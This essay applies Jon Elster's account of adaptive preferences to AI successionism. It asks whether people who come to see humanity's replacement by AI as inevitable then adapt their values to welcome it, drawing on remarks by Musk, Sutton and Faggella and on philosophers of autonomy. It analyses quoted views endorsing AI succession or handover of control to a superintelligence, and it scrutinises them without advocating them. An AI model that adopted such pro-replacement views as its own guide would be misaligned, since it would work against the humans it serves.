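# Adaptive preferences and the acceptance of AI succession as unavoidable

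## Expecting, accepting and welcoming replacement by AI

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms, without noticing, because of what they believe is possible. The political theorist Jon Elster's model was the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence would be good, or at least that people should welcome it. Some successionists also regard this replacement as unavoidable, so their preference for it may be adaptive. Someone who comes to believe that AI will replace humanity, and some years later says that this is a good thing, may have met a convincing argument in between. But they may also have come to see the replacement as good, without noticing, because they believed it would happen.

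Public remarks by Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, roughly follow this pattern. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. (A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do.) In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be such a bootloader, this time without expressing hope that it was not. Ginevra Davis compares the two posts in *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine. She reads the second as written by a man who had given up after a decade of trying, though she also finds some awe in it. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Musk predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity and said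 he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the chance that it would not be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post that the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) reproduces in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

These remarks establish little more than an order of events. Between the first post and the last, Musk co-founded OpenAI, fell out with it and started a rival, so he also acquired a large stake in the technology. His view may have changed because he increasingly expected replacement, because of that stake, or because of an argument he never mentioned in public. It is also unclear how much his view changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success*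 (2026), he recast his old warning but kept his concerns about AI safety.

### Who the successionists are

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs in *Mind Children* (1988). Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and reward), expects AI or technologically augmented humans to succeed today's humans and encourages people to think well of this. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not think that digital minds should take over.

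Successionists are few, but some of them work close to the technology. Faggella held one of his meetings at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and the Vox reporter Sigal Samuel found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. Attending did not imply agreement, and the guests included transhumanists, who want to keep some version of humanity going on better hardware. Faggella told a dissenting speaker that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with the speaker.

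The scope of the label "successionist" is disputed. Samuel defines successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if this meant human extinction. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word draws attention away from a larger group in Silicon Valley who want to become digital beings themselves and reject replacement by machines with no human ancestry. Torres expects biological humans to die out in either case. That forecast is debatable, and some of the people Torres has in mind say they want humans and posthumans to live side by side.

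In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. People survive a handover, possibly in great comfort, but no longer decide their future. Someone can favour that and be appalled by extinction, so support for handover does not count as support for succession.

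### One ranking, six attitudes

Much of the confusion about successionism comes from treating every calm remark about the end of humanity as approval of it. A small example keeps the attitudes apart. Take three possible futures:

- **H**: humanity continues.
- **S1**: AI replaces humanity, and the AIs are minds whose lives are worthwhile.
- **S2**: AI replaces humanity, and the machines feel nothing at all.

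Suppose a person ranks H above S1 and S1 above S2, and values them at +100, −20 and −100, where zero is a future that is neither good nor bad. S1 is slightly below zero because the person thinks the good lives of the AIs do not quite make up for the loss of everyone else. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how far apart two futures are, which a ranking alone does not. Now suppose the person concludes that H is impossible.

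| Attitude | What changes | Ranking afterwards | Value of S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting succession | The probability of H, which falls to about zero | H > S1 > S2 | −20 |
| Resignation | Conduct: the person stops acting to secure H | H > S1 > S2 | −20 |
| Conditional preference | The options under comparison, now only S1 and S2 | H > S1 > S2 | −20 |
| Reconciliation | The value of S1, which rises but stays below that of H | H > S1 > S2 | for example +40 |
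| Endorsement | The value of S1, which passes that of H | S1 > H > S2 | for example +120 |
| Working to bring succession about | Conduct: the person helps to build the successor | Either order of H and S1 | Any of these |

Expecting an outcome means believing it will happen, without ranking it any higher or lower than before. A doctor who expects a patient to die has expressed no view on whether the death would be good. Discussions of AI often combine expectation with welcome. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) moves from forecast to welcome in a single sentence, suggesting that one can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach and that people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". A listener could accept the forecast without welcoming the outcome. Sutton separated the two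 more clearly in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he called succession inevitable, allowed that it could turn out well or badly, and only then encouraged people to think positively about it. At an event in Singapore he was less guarded, and NUS News quotes him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good".

Resignation means ceasing to act against an outcome that one still thinks bad. A conditional preference ranks the remaining options when the best one is unavailable. The two often go together, as in the conversation that opens an essay by Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*. A man who builds AI at one of the large companies told her that permanent rule by a superintelligence was "not my preferred outcome", but that nobody could stop superintelligence any more and such rule was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. He was talking about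 handover, not extinction, so his options are not exactly S1 and S2, but the structure is the same. He still prefers another outcome but no longer expects it, so he ranks what is left. Quoting him as someone who favours AI rule would omit that preference, which is the most important part of his remark.

Nina Panickssery, who has argued at length against successionism, makes the same distinction. She writes that she would understand successionists if they were saying that the end of humanity is completely inevitable and that at least some other beings will go on existing. She even agrees that trying to build a worthy successor would be worthwhile if extinction were close to certain. But she rejects the further claim that people should be happy with replacement and choose it. In the terms of the example, she puts H first, and the reason she gives is a preference for her own kind, like the preference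 people have for their own families over strangers with better qualities. She can consistently put S1 above S2 while objecting to people who put S1 above H.

Reconciliation is harder to define because the person's values do change. They find a real good in S1 that they had overlooked or underrated, so their rating of S1 rises from −20 to, say, +40, while H stays at +100. One of Samuel's companions after the New York meeting, a researcher at a major AI company, told her that it would be all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that AIs have learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on, and on the cosmic level he was "okay with it". This is a consolation, but it includes no comparison with a future in which people are still alive, so he may or may not think a future without them is better. Musk's "somewhat reconciled" is looser than the sense used here, because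 the good he named was that he would be there to watch, which is good for him but doesn't make the outcome itself better.

Only endorsement, the judgement that succession would be better than a future in which humanity continues, moves S1 above H. It does not support S2. Faggella's case, as Samuel heard it, was that humanity carries the flame of consciousness and that AI might carry it further. A universe of unfeeling machines would contain no consciousness, so he has no reason to move S2 from the bottom of the list.

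The word "good" does not distinguish reconciliation from endorsement. A person at +40 and a person at +120 can both truthfully say that succession would be good, and both count as successionists under the broad definition because they would welcome it. But the first would still choose H if it were available, and the second would not. To tell them apart, one has to ask how they compare succession with H, and public statements seldom include that comparison. Torres reports that many people took Musk's post of October 2026 as a call for AI to replace humanity, among them the AI critic Gary Marcus, who found it terrifying. Teslo, more cautiously, writes that Musk seems to have made his peace with the possibility. Read literally, the post grades outcomes for a species that is already a bootloader. It leaves open whether being a bootloader is better than not being one, and in 2014 Musk hoped that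 we were not. The wording therefore fits a conditional preference as well as it fits endorsement, though the enthusiasm of "great success" makes mere resignation an unlikely reading.

Whether someone works to bring succession about is a poor guide to their ranking. An endorser may build the successor because they prefer S1 to H. Someone with the original ranking may do the same work because they think H is lost and want to prevent S2, which is the case Panickssery allows for. Others work for the salary or because the problem interests them. And an endorser who is certain that succession will come anyway has little reason to work for it.

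It is odd to endorse S1 because one believes H is impossible. If H is impossible, the only choices left are between S1 and S2, and the original ranking already settles those. Moving S1 above H may make the person feel better, which is worth something, but it changes no decision. If H is in fact still possible, the new ranking matters a great deal, because the person will now let H go, or help to end it, when by their original ranking they should have defended it.

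### Dissonance and motivated reasoning

Two ideas from psychology are often used to explain such a shift. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having beliefs, wishes or actions that clash. The American psychologist Leon Festinger introduced it in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), where he proposed that people reduce the discomfort by changing one of the things that clash. His stock example was the smoker who knows that smoking is harmful. The smoker can quit, begin to doubt the evidence, or dwell on the pleasures of smoking until they seem to outweigh the harm. People usually change whatever is easiest to change. Someone who believes that AI will replace humanity, and dreads it, may find the dread easier to change than the belief. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* traces the appeal of successionist ideas to this kind of discomfort.

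Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by what a person wants to conclude as well as by the evidence. In a 1990 review of experiments, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable to them. She argued that bias affects which memories they search, which arguments they find and how much proof they require. A motivated conclusion can therefore have good arguments behind it, and the person who holds it is usually sincere. The wish for a particular conclusion can come from dissonance, money, status or loyalty to colleagues.

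Motivated reasoning can also run in the opposite direction from the one in the puzzle, from approval to a belief in inevitability. A person who already likes the idea of succession, or who earns a living by building AI, has a motive to find it inevitable, because nobody can blame them for hastening what would have happened anyway. The two opinions may also share a cause. Someone who is deeply impressed by what machines can do may conclude both that nothing will stop them and that they deserve to take our place. So even if the same people hold both opinions, this does not show that one led to the other. The order in which they voiced the opinions is also weak evidence, since people do not always voice opinions in the order they formed them.

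Even when people approve of succession because they believe it is inevitable, two questions remain. The first is when such a change of mind is rational, and the second is when it is no evidence about whether succession is good. Someone who stops grieving over what they cannot change may be acting sensibly, but perhaps not if they stopped because they talked themselves into a falsehood. A person might also have excellent reasons to make peace with succession, such as a calmer life, that have no bearing on its merits. And a person who came to approve of it only to escape a painful thought might still be right.

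## Elster's account of adaptive preferences

In La Fontaine's seventeenth-century verse version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe red grapes at the top of a trellis. He would gladly eat them, but when he cannot reach them, he says they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this was not better than complaining. The lines are the epigraph to the title chapter in the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes*. Elster's answer is, roughly, that the fox may well feel better but has still lost something.

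*Sour grapes*, a 1982 paper published a year before the book, explains a difficulty for the utilitarians Elster was arguing with, who judge outcomes by how far they satisfy people's wants. Suppose someone keeps the fox away from the grapes. The fox thinks they are sour, so he has no unsatisfied want and the utilitarian can record no loss. But he thinks they are sour only because he had concluded that he would never get them. His exclusion produced his preference, so the preference is a poor justification for keeping him away.

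Elster calls this process adaptive preference formation. He argues that it happens because wanting many things one cannot have is very hard to live with. Something like a drive relieves the strain by adjusting the person's wants to what is possible, and he suggests Festinger's reduction of dissonance as one such mechanism. The person does not choose the change or see it happen. *The Politics of Sour Grapes* (2013) adds wounded self-esteem, a motive that Elster leaves out. A fox who admits that the grapes are good must also admit that he failed to get them. Someone who has spent years trying to keep AI under human control might likewise find it easier to say that succession is fine than to admit failure.

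Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He compares pre-industrial society (x), industrial society (y) and a more prosperous industrial society (z). Elster supposes that people in x are content and rank x first. Life in y teaches people to want more, so they rank z over y and y over x. He also supposes that they want so much more than they can get that total satisfaction is lower in y than it was in x. A utilitarian who looks only at rankings cannot choose between x and y, because people in each society prefer their own. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to recommend x. Elster rejects that recommendation. The people in y are frustrated, but they no longer adapt their wants to a poor life, and he thinks this gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction, since otherwise one could solve social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers".

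The same reasoning applies to the person who values H (humanity continues) at +100, S1 (conscious successors) at −20 and S2 (unfeeling machines) at −100, and then concludes that H is impossible. If everybody reached that conclusion and came to welcome S1 as a result, S1 would satisfy everybody's wants, but that would be a bad reason to bring it about.

### Changing the belief and changing the wish

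The philosopher Richard Holton points out in his preface to the new edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) that the fable is a slightly awkward model for Elster's idea, because the fox says something false about the grapes. If the fox had simply stopped wanting them, he would have made no mistake, and strictly speaking only then would he have an adaptive preference. Misjudging how ripe they are is wishful thinking or rationalisation, which changes how he perceives the situation but not his tastes. Elster illustrates the difference with a man who misses a promotion. The man changes a belief if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, and a wish if he decides that the top job is not worth having.

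People who make their peace with succession may do so by adopting a belief, such as "the AIs will be conscious", or a preference, such as "I do not mind our ending". In the example, the belief determines whether the person expects S1 or S2. Suppose they have given up on H and think it as likely as not that the successors will be conscious. The future they expect is then worth −60, halfway between −20 and −100. If they talk themselves into being 90 per cent sure, it is worth −28. They will feel a good deal better, although they rate the three futures as they did before. Complete certainty would bring them only to −20, still far below H. With these values, wishful thinking about machine consciousness can make someone calmer about succession, but to endorse it they would have to value S1 or H differently.

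A belief can change those valuations too. Someone who becomes convinced that a surviving humanity would spend the next thousand years at war will rate H lower, much as the fox rates the grapes lower once he thinks they are green. According to a note in *The Politics of Sour Grapes*, Elster conceded that adaptive preferences and rationalisations are sometimes indistinguishable. They are still worth trying to separate, because a belief can be true or false. We can look for evidence about machine consciousness or the likelihood of war, even if it is hard to find, but no comparable evidence would show that a person is wrong not to mind.

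A wishful belief can have good evidence behind it, as can motivated reasoning in general. Elster imagines a man who believes he is about to be promoted and has good reasons for believing it, but would have believed it even without them.

### Learning, precommitment and forbidden fruit

Preferences also change because people learn things. Elster discusses the economist Amartya Sen's remark that farm labourers may be reluctant to move to the city yet come to prefer it once they live there. A labourer who changes his mind may have learned what city life is like, or he may have grown used to it and resigned himself. To tell which, Elster imagines sending him back to the countryside. He will come to prefer it again if he had adapted to the city, but moving back will not by itself undo a preference based on what he learned. Elster admits that the test is rough, since addictions are also hard to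 reverse and people sometimes lose what they have learned.

For a successionist, the equivalent of the journey home is a change in which outcomes look likely. Suppose someone came to rank S1 above H during years in which they thought H impossible, and then a well-enforced treaty against building superhuman AI made H look likely again. If they went back to preferring H, their ranking had probably been adaptive. If they had instead changed their ranking because they learned something about the minds of machines, the treaty would not make it any less true, and they would have no reason to go back.

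It can be painful to start wanting something again after giving up on it. *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the United States Army, found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The usual explanation was that frequent promotions raised excessive hopes. Elster's alternative is that soldiers with almost no chance of promotion had stopped wanting it, while soldiers with a fair chance had started wanting it again. He calls this return of the wish "release from adaptive preferences". If he is right, some people who are now serene about AI succession would become less happy on hearing that humanity had a good chance of avoiding it.

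Precommitment, in Elster's use, means deliberately restricting one's own options. Some couples marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Like people with adaptive preferences, they end up wanting what they have, but their wish to stay together came first and led them to accept the restriction. An AI developer who preferred S1 from the outset and works to make it irreversible is in the same position. Elster warns that precommitment can turn into adaptive preference. A couple may marry for love and later stay in love only because leaving has become difficult. The developer might likewise go on preferring S1 mainly because no alternative is left.

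The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to give others the desires one wants them to have. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in the ancient world, Elster doubts that rulers can usually do this on purpose. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but the subjects become content because they could not otherwise bear their situation. Similarly, AI companies might benefit if the public welcomed AI succession, but this would not show that the companies had caused that attitude, since Elster's mechanism would work without their help.

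The opposite of sour grapes is the attraction of forbidden fruit, which Elster calls counteradaptive preference. Someone who prefers London when living in Paris, and Paris when living in London, has preferences that depend on what is available but favor what they don't have. Elster shows how destructive this can be by describing a person who craves variety and accepts any trade that gives them more of whichever of two goods they have less of. Starting with ½ a unit of one good and 1½ of the other, they accept ¾ and ½, then ¼ and ¾, then ⅜ and ¼. Each trade seems to them an improvement, but after three trades their total has fallen from 2 units to ⅝. In the succession example, a counteradaptive person would have given little thought to humanity's future until AI threatened it, and would now value H at +200. Psychologists call this kind of reaction reactance.

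In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) describes sour grapes and forbidden fruit as opposed mechanisms. By a mechanism he means a familiar causal pattern that we can recognise once it has occurred, even though we don't know in general what triggers it. When an option disappears, one person may stop wanting it (sour grapes), another may want it more (forbidden fruit), and a third may be unmoved. Elster's account therefore does not predict that people who think AI succession inevitable will come to favour it, and can at most explain why some of them do.

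### Signs of adaptation

Outsiders can seldom observe a preference as it forms, so Elster looks for signs of adaptation in the result. First, adaptive preferences tend to overshoot, making people meeker than their situation requires. Second, they usually lower a person's opinion of what is out of reach, whereas people who set out to change their own wants try to raise their opinion of what they can have. In Elster's example, a man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the defects of the wise and beautiful women who rejected him, or he can cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him.

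People can come to approve of succession by thinking less of humanity (sour grapes) or more of the successor (sweet lemons). Either change is enough to make them rank S1 above H, and so is a moderate amount of both.

| | Value of H | Value of S1 | Value of S2 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before giving up on H | +100 | −20 | −100 | H > S1 > S2 |
| Sour grapes only | −40 | −20 | −100 | S1 > H > S2 |
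| Sweet lemon only | +100 | +120 | −100 | S1 > H > S2 |
| Some of each | +30 | +40 | −100 | S1 > H > S2 |

Sour grapes and sweet lemon produce the same final ranking, but sweet lemon leaves the person better off. With sour grapes alone, the person stops missing the alternative but still expects a future worth −20, whereas with sweet lemon alone they look forward to one worth +120. Elster makes the general point that both changes reduce frustration, but raising one's opinion of what is possible leaves one better off than lowering one's opinion of what is impossible.

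If Elster is right about the usual direction, contempt for humanity gives more reason than admiration for machines to suspect that a successionist's preference is adaptive. Someone who decided that people were finished, and soon after began to say that they are cruel and short-sighted and have had their turn, would fit his description well. But people can also form a low opinion of humanity by reading history. Elster describes only a tendency, and in the paper he supports it with a reference to Serge-Christophe Kolm's economic analysis of Buddhism, not an experiment.

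The numbers also make overshooting easier to define. The person's frustration comes from the distance between the best future they can imagine and the best they think available, which is 120 points at the start. The frustration disappears when H and S1 tie, either because H falls to −20 or because S1 rises to +100. Reconciliation, with S1 at +40 and H still at +100, leaves a distance of 60. Endorsement overshoots because it continues past the tie, when there is no frustration left to relieve.

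Elster comes close to drawing the same line. He tentatively proposes a condition that autonomous preferences should meet when a person's options change. If P₁ is the person's strict preference relation under the old set of options and P₂ is the one under the new set, there should be no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. A strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but no strict preference should reverse. In his example, a free civilian would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, where freedom is no longer possible, the same person might come to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. Being a guard now ranks above both freedom and imprisonment instead of below them, and Elster sees no way the loss of an option could justify that.

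Several of the responses to losing H satisfy the condition. A person who thought S1 and S2 equally catastrophic may begin to distinguish them once they are the only futures left, because the difference now matters. Reconciliation also satisfies the condition, since it doesn't reverse any ranking. Even indifference between H and S1 is acceptable. In the camp case, Elster says that indifference between freedom and imprisonment, with both still ranked above being a guard, would show "a truly Stoic mastery of self". Endorsement violates the condition, since H > S1 has become S1 > H. This counts against the endorser only if the options are all that has changed. An argument can also reverse a ranking, and a person persuaded by one has learned something.

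We can also sometimes show that a preference is not adaptive. If I want to do something and know that I am free to do it or not, necessity cannot have shaped my want. By the same reasoning, a successionist who thinks humanity could perfectly well continue, and still ranks S1 first, does not have an adaptive preference, though the preference may be wrong in other ways. Elster is more suspicious when the best option available is also the best imaginable. People who think that succession is bound to come and that nothing better could happen are in that situation, though they may simply be lucky.

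### Colburn's objection

These signs help identify adaptation, but they do not explain what is wrong with it. The political philosopher Brian Barry raised this objection in his 1983 review of the book in the London Review of Books. He agreed that a fox who deludes himself about the grapes is plausibly irrational. But most of us come to like what we can get and stop liking what we cannot, and Barry asked why Elster did not regard this as "non-rational but fortunate". British people in 1850 cared more for knick-knacks and less for poaching than their predecessors in 1750, and Barry saw no delusion in that. Elster's only answer, as far as Barry could find, was that adaptation is a causal process that happens without the person's awareness. Barry thought this insufficient because every desire has causes.

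The question is more awkward for Elster because he approves of character planning, which means deliberately reshaping one's wishes to fit what is possible. Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended it. The man who missed his promotion practises it if he notices his frustration, understands it and rearranges his life to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job allows. In the succession example, a person who concluded that H is lost would practise it by reading and reflecting in order to appreciate what would be good in S1. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster admits he was too enthusiastic about how far people can do this, and sees "hubris" in the idea of mastering one's soul. He still thinks that character planning is compatible with autonomy and that adaptation threatens it, even though both start from frustration and end with wants that fit what is possible.

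In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011) accepts that verdict but thinks Elster never justified it. He finds in Elster's writing three different ways to distinguish character planning from adaptive preference, and rejects them all.

In some passages Elster treats adaptation as a purely causal process and character planning as something the person engineers. Colburn replies that character planning has causes too. Elsewhere Elster's distinction is that adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. But most wants form unconsciously, including the wish for dinner or sleep, and it would be strange to conclude that these wishes threaten our autonomy. Elster also writes that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences, which are wishes about what to wish for, shape planned ones. Colburn replies that people can also plan in order to satisfy an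 ordinary appetite. A person who is always hungry might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food to get as much food as possible.

Wishes about wishes can also be suspect. Marilyn Friedman's *Autonomy and the split-level self* (1986) describes a wife brought up to believe that she should obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. In Colburn's development of the case, this higher-order wish leads her to suppress the lower one without noticing. If meta-preferences distinguished character planning from adaptive preference formation, this would count as character planning, yet her reluctance to wash up seems more autonomous than her wish to be obedient. Colburn adds that the wish to be obedient might itself be adaptive, a response to how little a chauvinistic society offers an independent-minded woman. Elster had allowed that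 second-order wants can lack autonomy, as in people addicted to willpower, but he did not think such cases centrally important.

Meta-preferences that are themselves adaptive may be more important for succession. An engineer might believe that a rational person should not be attached to their own species, and therefore try to stop caring about H. By the meta-preference criterion, he is planning his character, and doing it well. But he may have acquired his ideal of rationality in a workplace where everyone took succession for granted, in which case the ideal itself could be adaptive.

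Colburn replaces all three lines with covert influence. An influence on someone's preference is covert if it would stop explaining the preference once the person knew about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. In the interval people want ice cream and suppose that they want it for its taste. If they learn about the advertisements, they may find their own reasons for having an ice cream, which then explain the wish, or they may disown the wish as a craving that the cinema planted. Either way, the advertisements no longer explain a wish that they sincerely hold as their own.

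The fox is in the same position as the audience. He could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so only because they were out of reach. By contrast, a person who plans their character can fully explain what they are doing and carry on. Colburn takes autonomy to be deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and people have not decided for themselves if the explanation of their convictions has to stay hidden from them. He acknowledges that this will not persuade readers who understand autonomy differently or think it unimportant.

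By his criterion, successionists can ask themselves whether they would still think S1 better than H if they learned that they think so only because they gave up on H. If they would not, their preference is covertly influenced, which is not true of someone who says openly that they have worked to accept S1. Musk at least acknowledged an adjustment when he said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome.

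Colburn's covert influence criterion works less well for the fox in Holton's variation, who has no false belief but has lost his appetite. He could notice that he lost it when the grapes turned out to be too high and still not want them, because his lack of appetite does not depend on his being ignorant of its cause. Colburn can say that the process was unconscious while it lasted, but he has already argued that unconscious processes are often harmless. His criterion therefore seems to leave out many of the everyday adjustments Barry had in mind. That may be a merit, since several philosophers defend such adjustments as rational.

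Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes character planning from sour grapes by the result. He argues that only character planning leaves the person with a coherent set of preferences. On Colburn's summary, a planner typically revises the reasons behind a ranking along with the ranking itself, whereas the fox changes his mind only about these particular grapes. A successionist who favours S1 because the successors would be more intelligent, but who would be horrified if clever people replaced less clever ones, looks like the fox. An outsider can discover this inconsistency by asking a few questions, which is easier than reconstructing the history of a preference. But a person could adapt so thoroughly that all their related opinions changed as well, and Bovens's test would then fail to detect the adaptation.

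### Wants and judgements about the world

Elster's examples mostly concern things people might have for themselves, such as grapes, a job, a spouse or a home in the city, but to endorse succession is to judge what would be good for the world. No individual can choose between H and S1 the way the labourer can choose between the farm and the factory, so "what is possible" here means what is possible for humanity as a whole.

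This affects what adaptation can achieve. When the labourer comes to like the city, it becomes better for him, because his enjoyment is a large part of what makes a place good to live in. Similarly, a fox who loses his taste for grapes loses less by going without them. Someone who comes to approve of S1 may be happier for the rest of their life, but their approval does nothing for the AIs and does not bring back anyone whom S1 eliminates, so if S1 was worse than H before they changed their mind, it is still worse afterwards.

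Endorsement is also closer to belief than most wants are. Colburn quotes Elster's remark that autonomy is for desires "what judgment is for belief", and an endorsement calls for both autonomy and judgment. Wanting grapes needs no justification, but a person who says that the world would be better under S1 owes others some reasons, and the fact that S1 was going to happen anyway is not one of them. Colburn's criterion therefore suits endorsements better than it suits appetites. People who notice that they lost interest in the grapes when the grapes went out of reach can easily remain uninterested, but it is harder for them to keep judging that humanity's end would be an improvement after noticing that they think so only because they expect it.

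Elster ended his 1982 paper by concluding that "ethics needs history", because one cannot always tell from the preferences themselves whether they are adaptive. In a companion essay he drew the same conclusion about beliefs, since one cannot tell whether a belief is rational just by comparing it with the evidence. Applying his account to a successionist would require knowing when that person came to think succession inevitable, how they ranked H and S1 before that, and which arguments they had encountered by the time the ranking changed.

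## When fitting one's wishes to the unavoidable is rational

Elster approved of character planning, so he did not condemn every adjustment to necessity. In *Sour Grapes* he described the idea that freedom consists in "the ability to accept and embrace the inevitable" as a respectable and, he believed, valid doctrine. Hugh Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) quotes this remark and argues that Elster should also have approved of most of the ordinary ways people get over what they cannot have.

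Breakey separates five changes that writers on adaptive preferences often conflate. The table applies each to a person who has given up on H, the future in which humanity continues.

| Mechanism | What happens to the wish | The person who has given up on H |
|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | It remains, but the person thinks it wrong to act on it | Wants humanity to continue and regards this as a prejudice |
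| Learned helplessness or worthlessness | It remains, but the person thinks that acting is useless or that their wishes do not count | Wants humanity to continue and no longer sees why that should move anyone |
| Hellenistic adaptation | It goes, because it was making the person unhappy | No longer wants H |
| Sour grapes | It goes, because the person now believes that the thing is not worth having | Believes that H would be a bad future for anybody |
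| Habitual disparagement | It remains underneath a layer of scorn | Thinks of war and cruelty whenever humanity comes up |

Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation. He names it after the period in which Stoicism and Epicureanism arose, since both schools started from the observation that happiness depends closely on getting what one wants. This adaptation can be a strict regimen or a largely unconscious fading of desire. He requires only that the person is aware on some level of not getting what they want, is unhappy about it and has no reason to expect better. He therefore accepts as respectable many of the changes that Elster distrusted for being unplanned.

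Breakey defines sour grapes more narrowly than Elster does, counting only the fox's unfounded belief about the grapes and not a mere loss of appetite. He guesses that Elster was mostly describing habitual disparagement. That would explain why adaptive preferences overshoot, turn into contempt for the unavailable option, and vanish so quickly when that option returns. On this reading, if a successionist went back to preferring H after a treaty made it likely again, they had wanted H all along.

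### Reasons to stop wanting

A hopeless wish ends in disappointment, and until then it causes fear and stress because the person can't control the outcome. Some wants are also uncomfortable simply to have, as an itch is. And a hopeless wish takes time and effort away from wishes that the person could satisfy. Someone who lies awake over the end of humanity may suffer all of these harms, without any benefit if that end really can't be prevented.

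One could object that happiness isn't everything, and that people who stop wanting something good have lost sight of it. Breakey replies that what is good for human beings must bear some relation to what they can do. Even the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, a prominent critic of adaptive preferences, agrees that we are better off for having given up the childhood wish to fly. But this example fits succession poorly, because nobody could ever fly by flapping their arms, whereas humanity has continued for a very long time and H only requires it to keep doing so.

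Breakey also points out that people adapt to many grim circumstances but tend to become helpless when they are powerless in nearly everything, which counts against easy acceptance. He takes this as a hint that everyone needs control over some parts of their life, and that adaptation cannot remove this need. If people who expect machines to take over became apathetic rather than contented, that would suggest they were losing something they needed.

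He also considers the worry that adaptation makes for a small and mediocre life. He replies that the Stoics worked hard, but their happiness depended on acting well, which bad luck could not take from them, and not on the result. Someone could campaign for H in this spirit, with great energy, without longing for it or being miserable about the odds.

Breakey thinks that adaptation can even increase autonomy. A person who burns old photographs of a former lover, or tells themselves to make the best of things, is shaping their own ends, though with much less effort than a Stoic. The Stoic Epictetus warned that anyone who wants what other people can grant or withhold has made those people their master. H currently depends on the decisions of a few companies and governments, so a person who stops wanting it has in one sense escaped their power, but the companies also have one fewer opponent.

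### Bruckner's test and the pressure on reflection

Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in a 2009 article that Breakey draws on. He proposed that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it, regardless of where it came from. Breakey's example of Amy shows the appeal of this test. Her parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game and would feel its loss deeply. Her preference has a bad history, but it would be odd to tell her it isn't a real reason to play.

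Breakey presumes that people would usually endorse a preference they had adapted for the sake of happiness, since nearly everyone counts their own happiness among their goals. He makes an exception for adaptation that rests on a mistake. Epictetus described girls who, from the age of fourteen, found that men valued them only for pleasure, and who began to adorn themselves and place all their hopes in doing so. They misjudged how long such happiness would last and what else might have made them happy. Breakey expects that a well-informed person would not endorse a preference formed this way.

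But the girls might well have endorsed it. They learned what counts as a good life from the same flattery that gave them the preference, so they would have judged the preference by that standard. The engineer whose colleagues all take succession for granted has the same problem. If he examines his approval of S1, the future with conscious successors, he will probably ask the questions his colleagues ask and find their answers convincing. Requiring him to reflect with full information would solve the problem in theory, but nobody could meet that requirement.

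Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, partly met this difficulty. He argued that Colburn had not shown anything to be wrong with covertly influenced preferences, but added that if he revised his earlier defence, he would say explicitly that people must reflect on how a preference was formed as well as on its content. He also distinguished what first caused a preference from what sustains it now. A successionist might therefore truthfully admit, "I began to favour S1 when I lost hope for H, but I favour it today because of what I have learned about machine minds." One could check this by carrying out Elster's reversal test in imagination, supposing that H is still available and seeing whether one still approves of S1. It would also help to reflect with people who never gave up on H.

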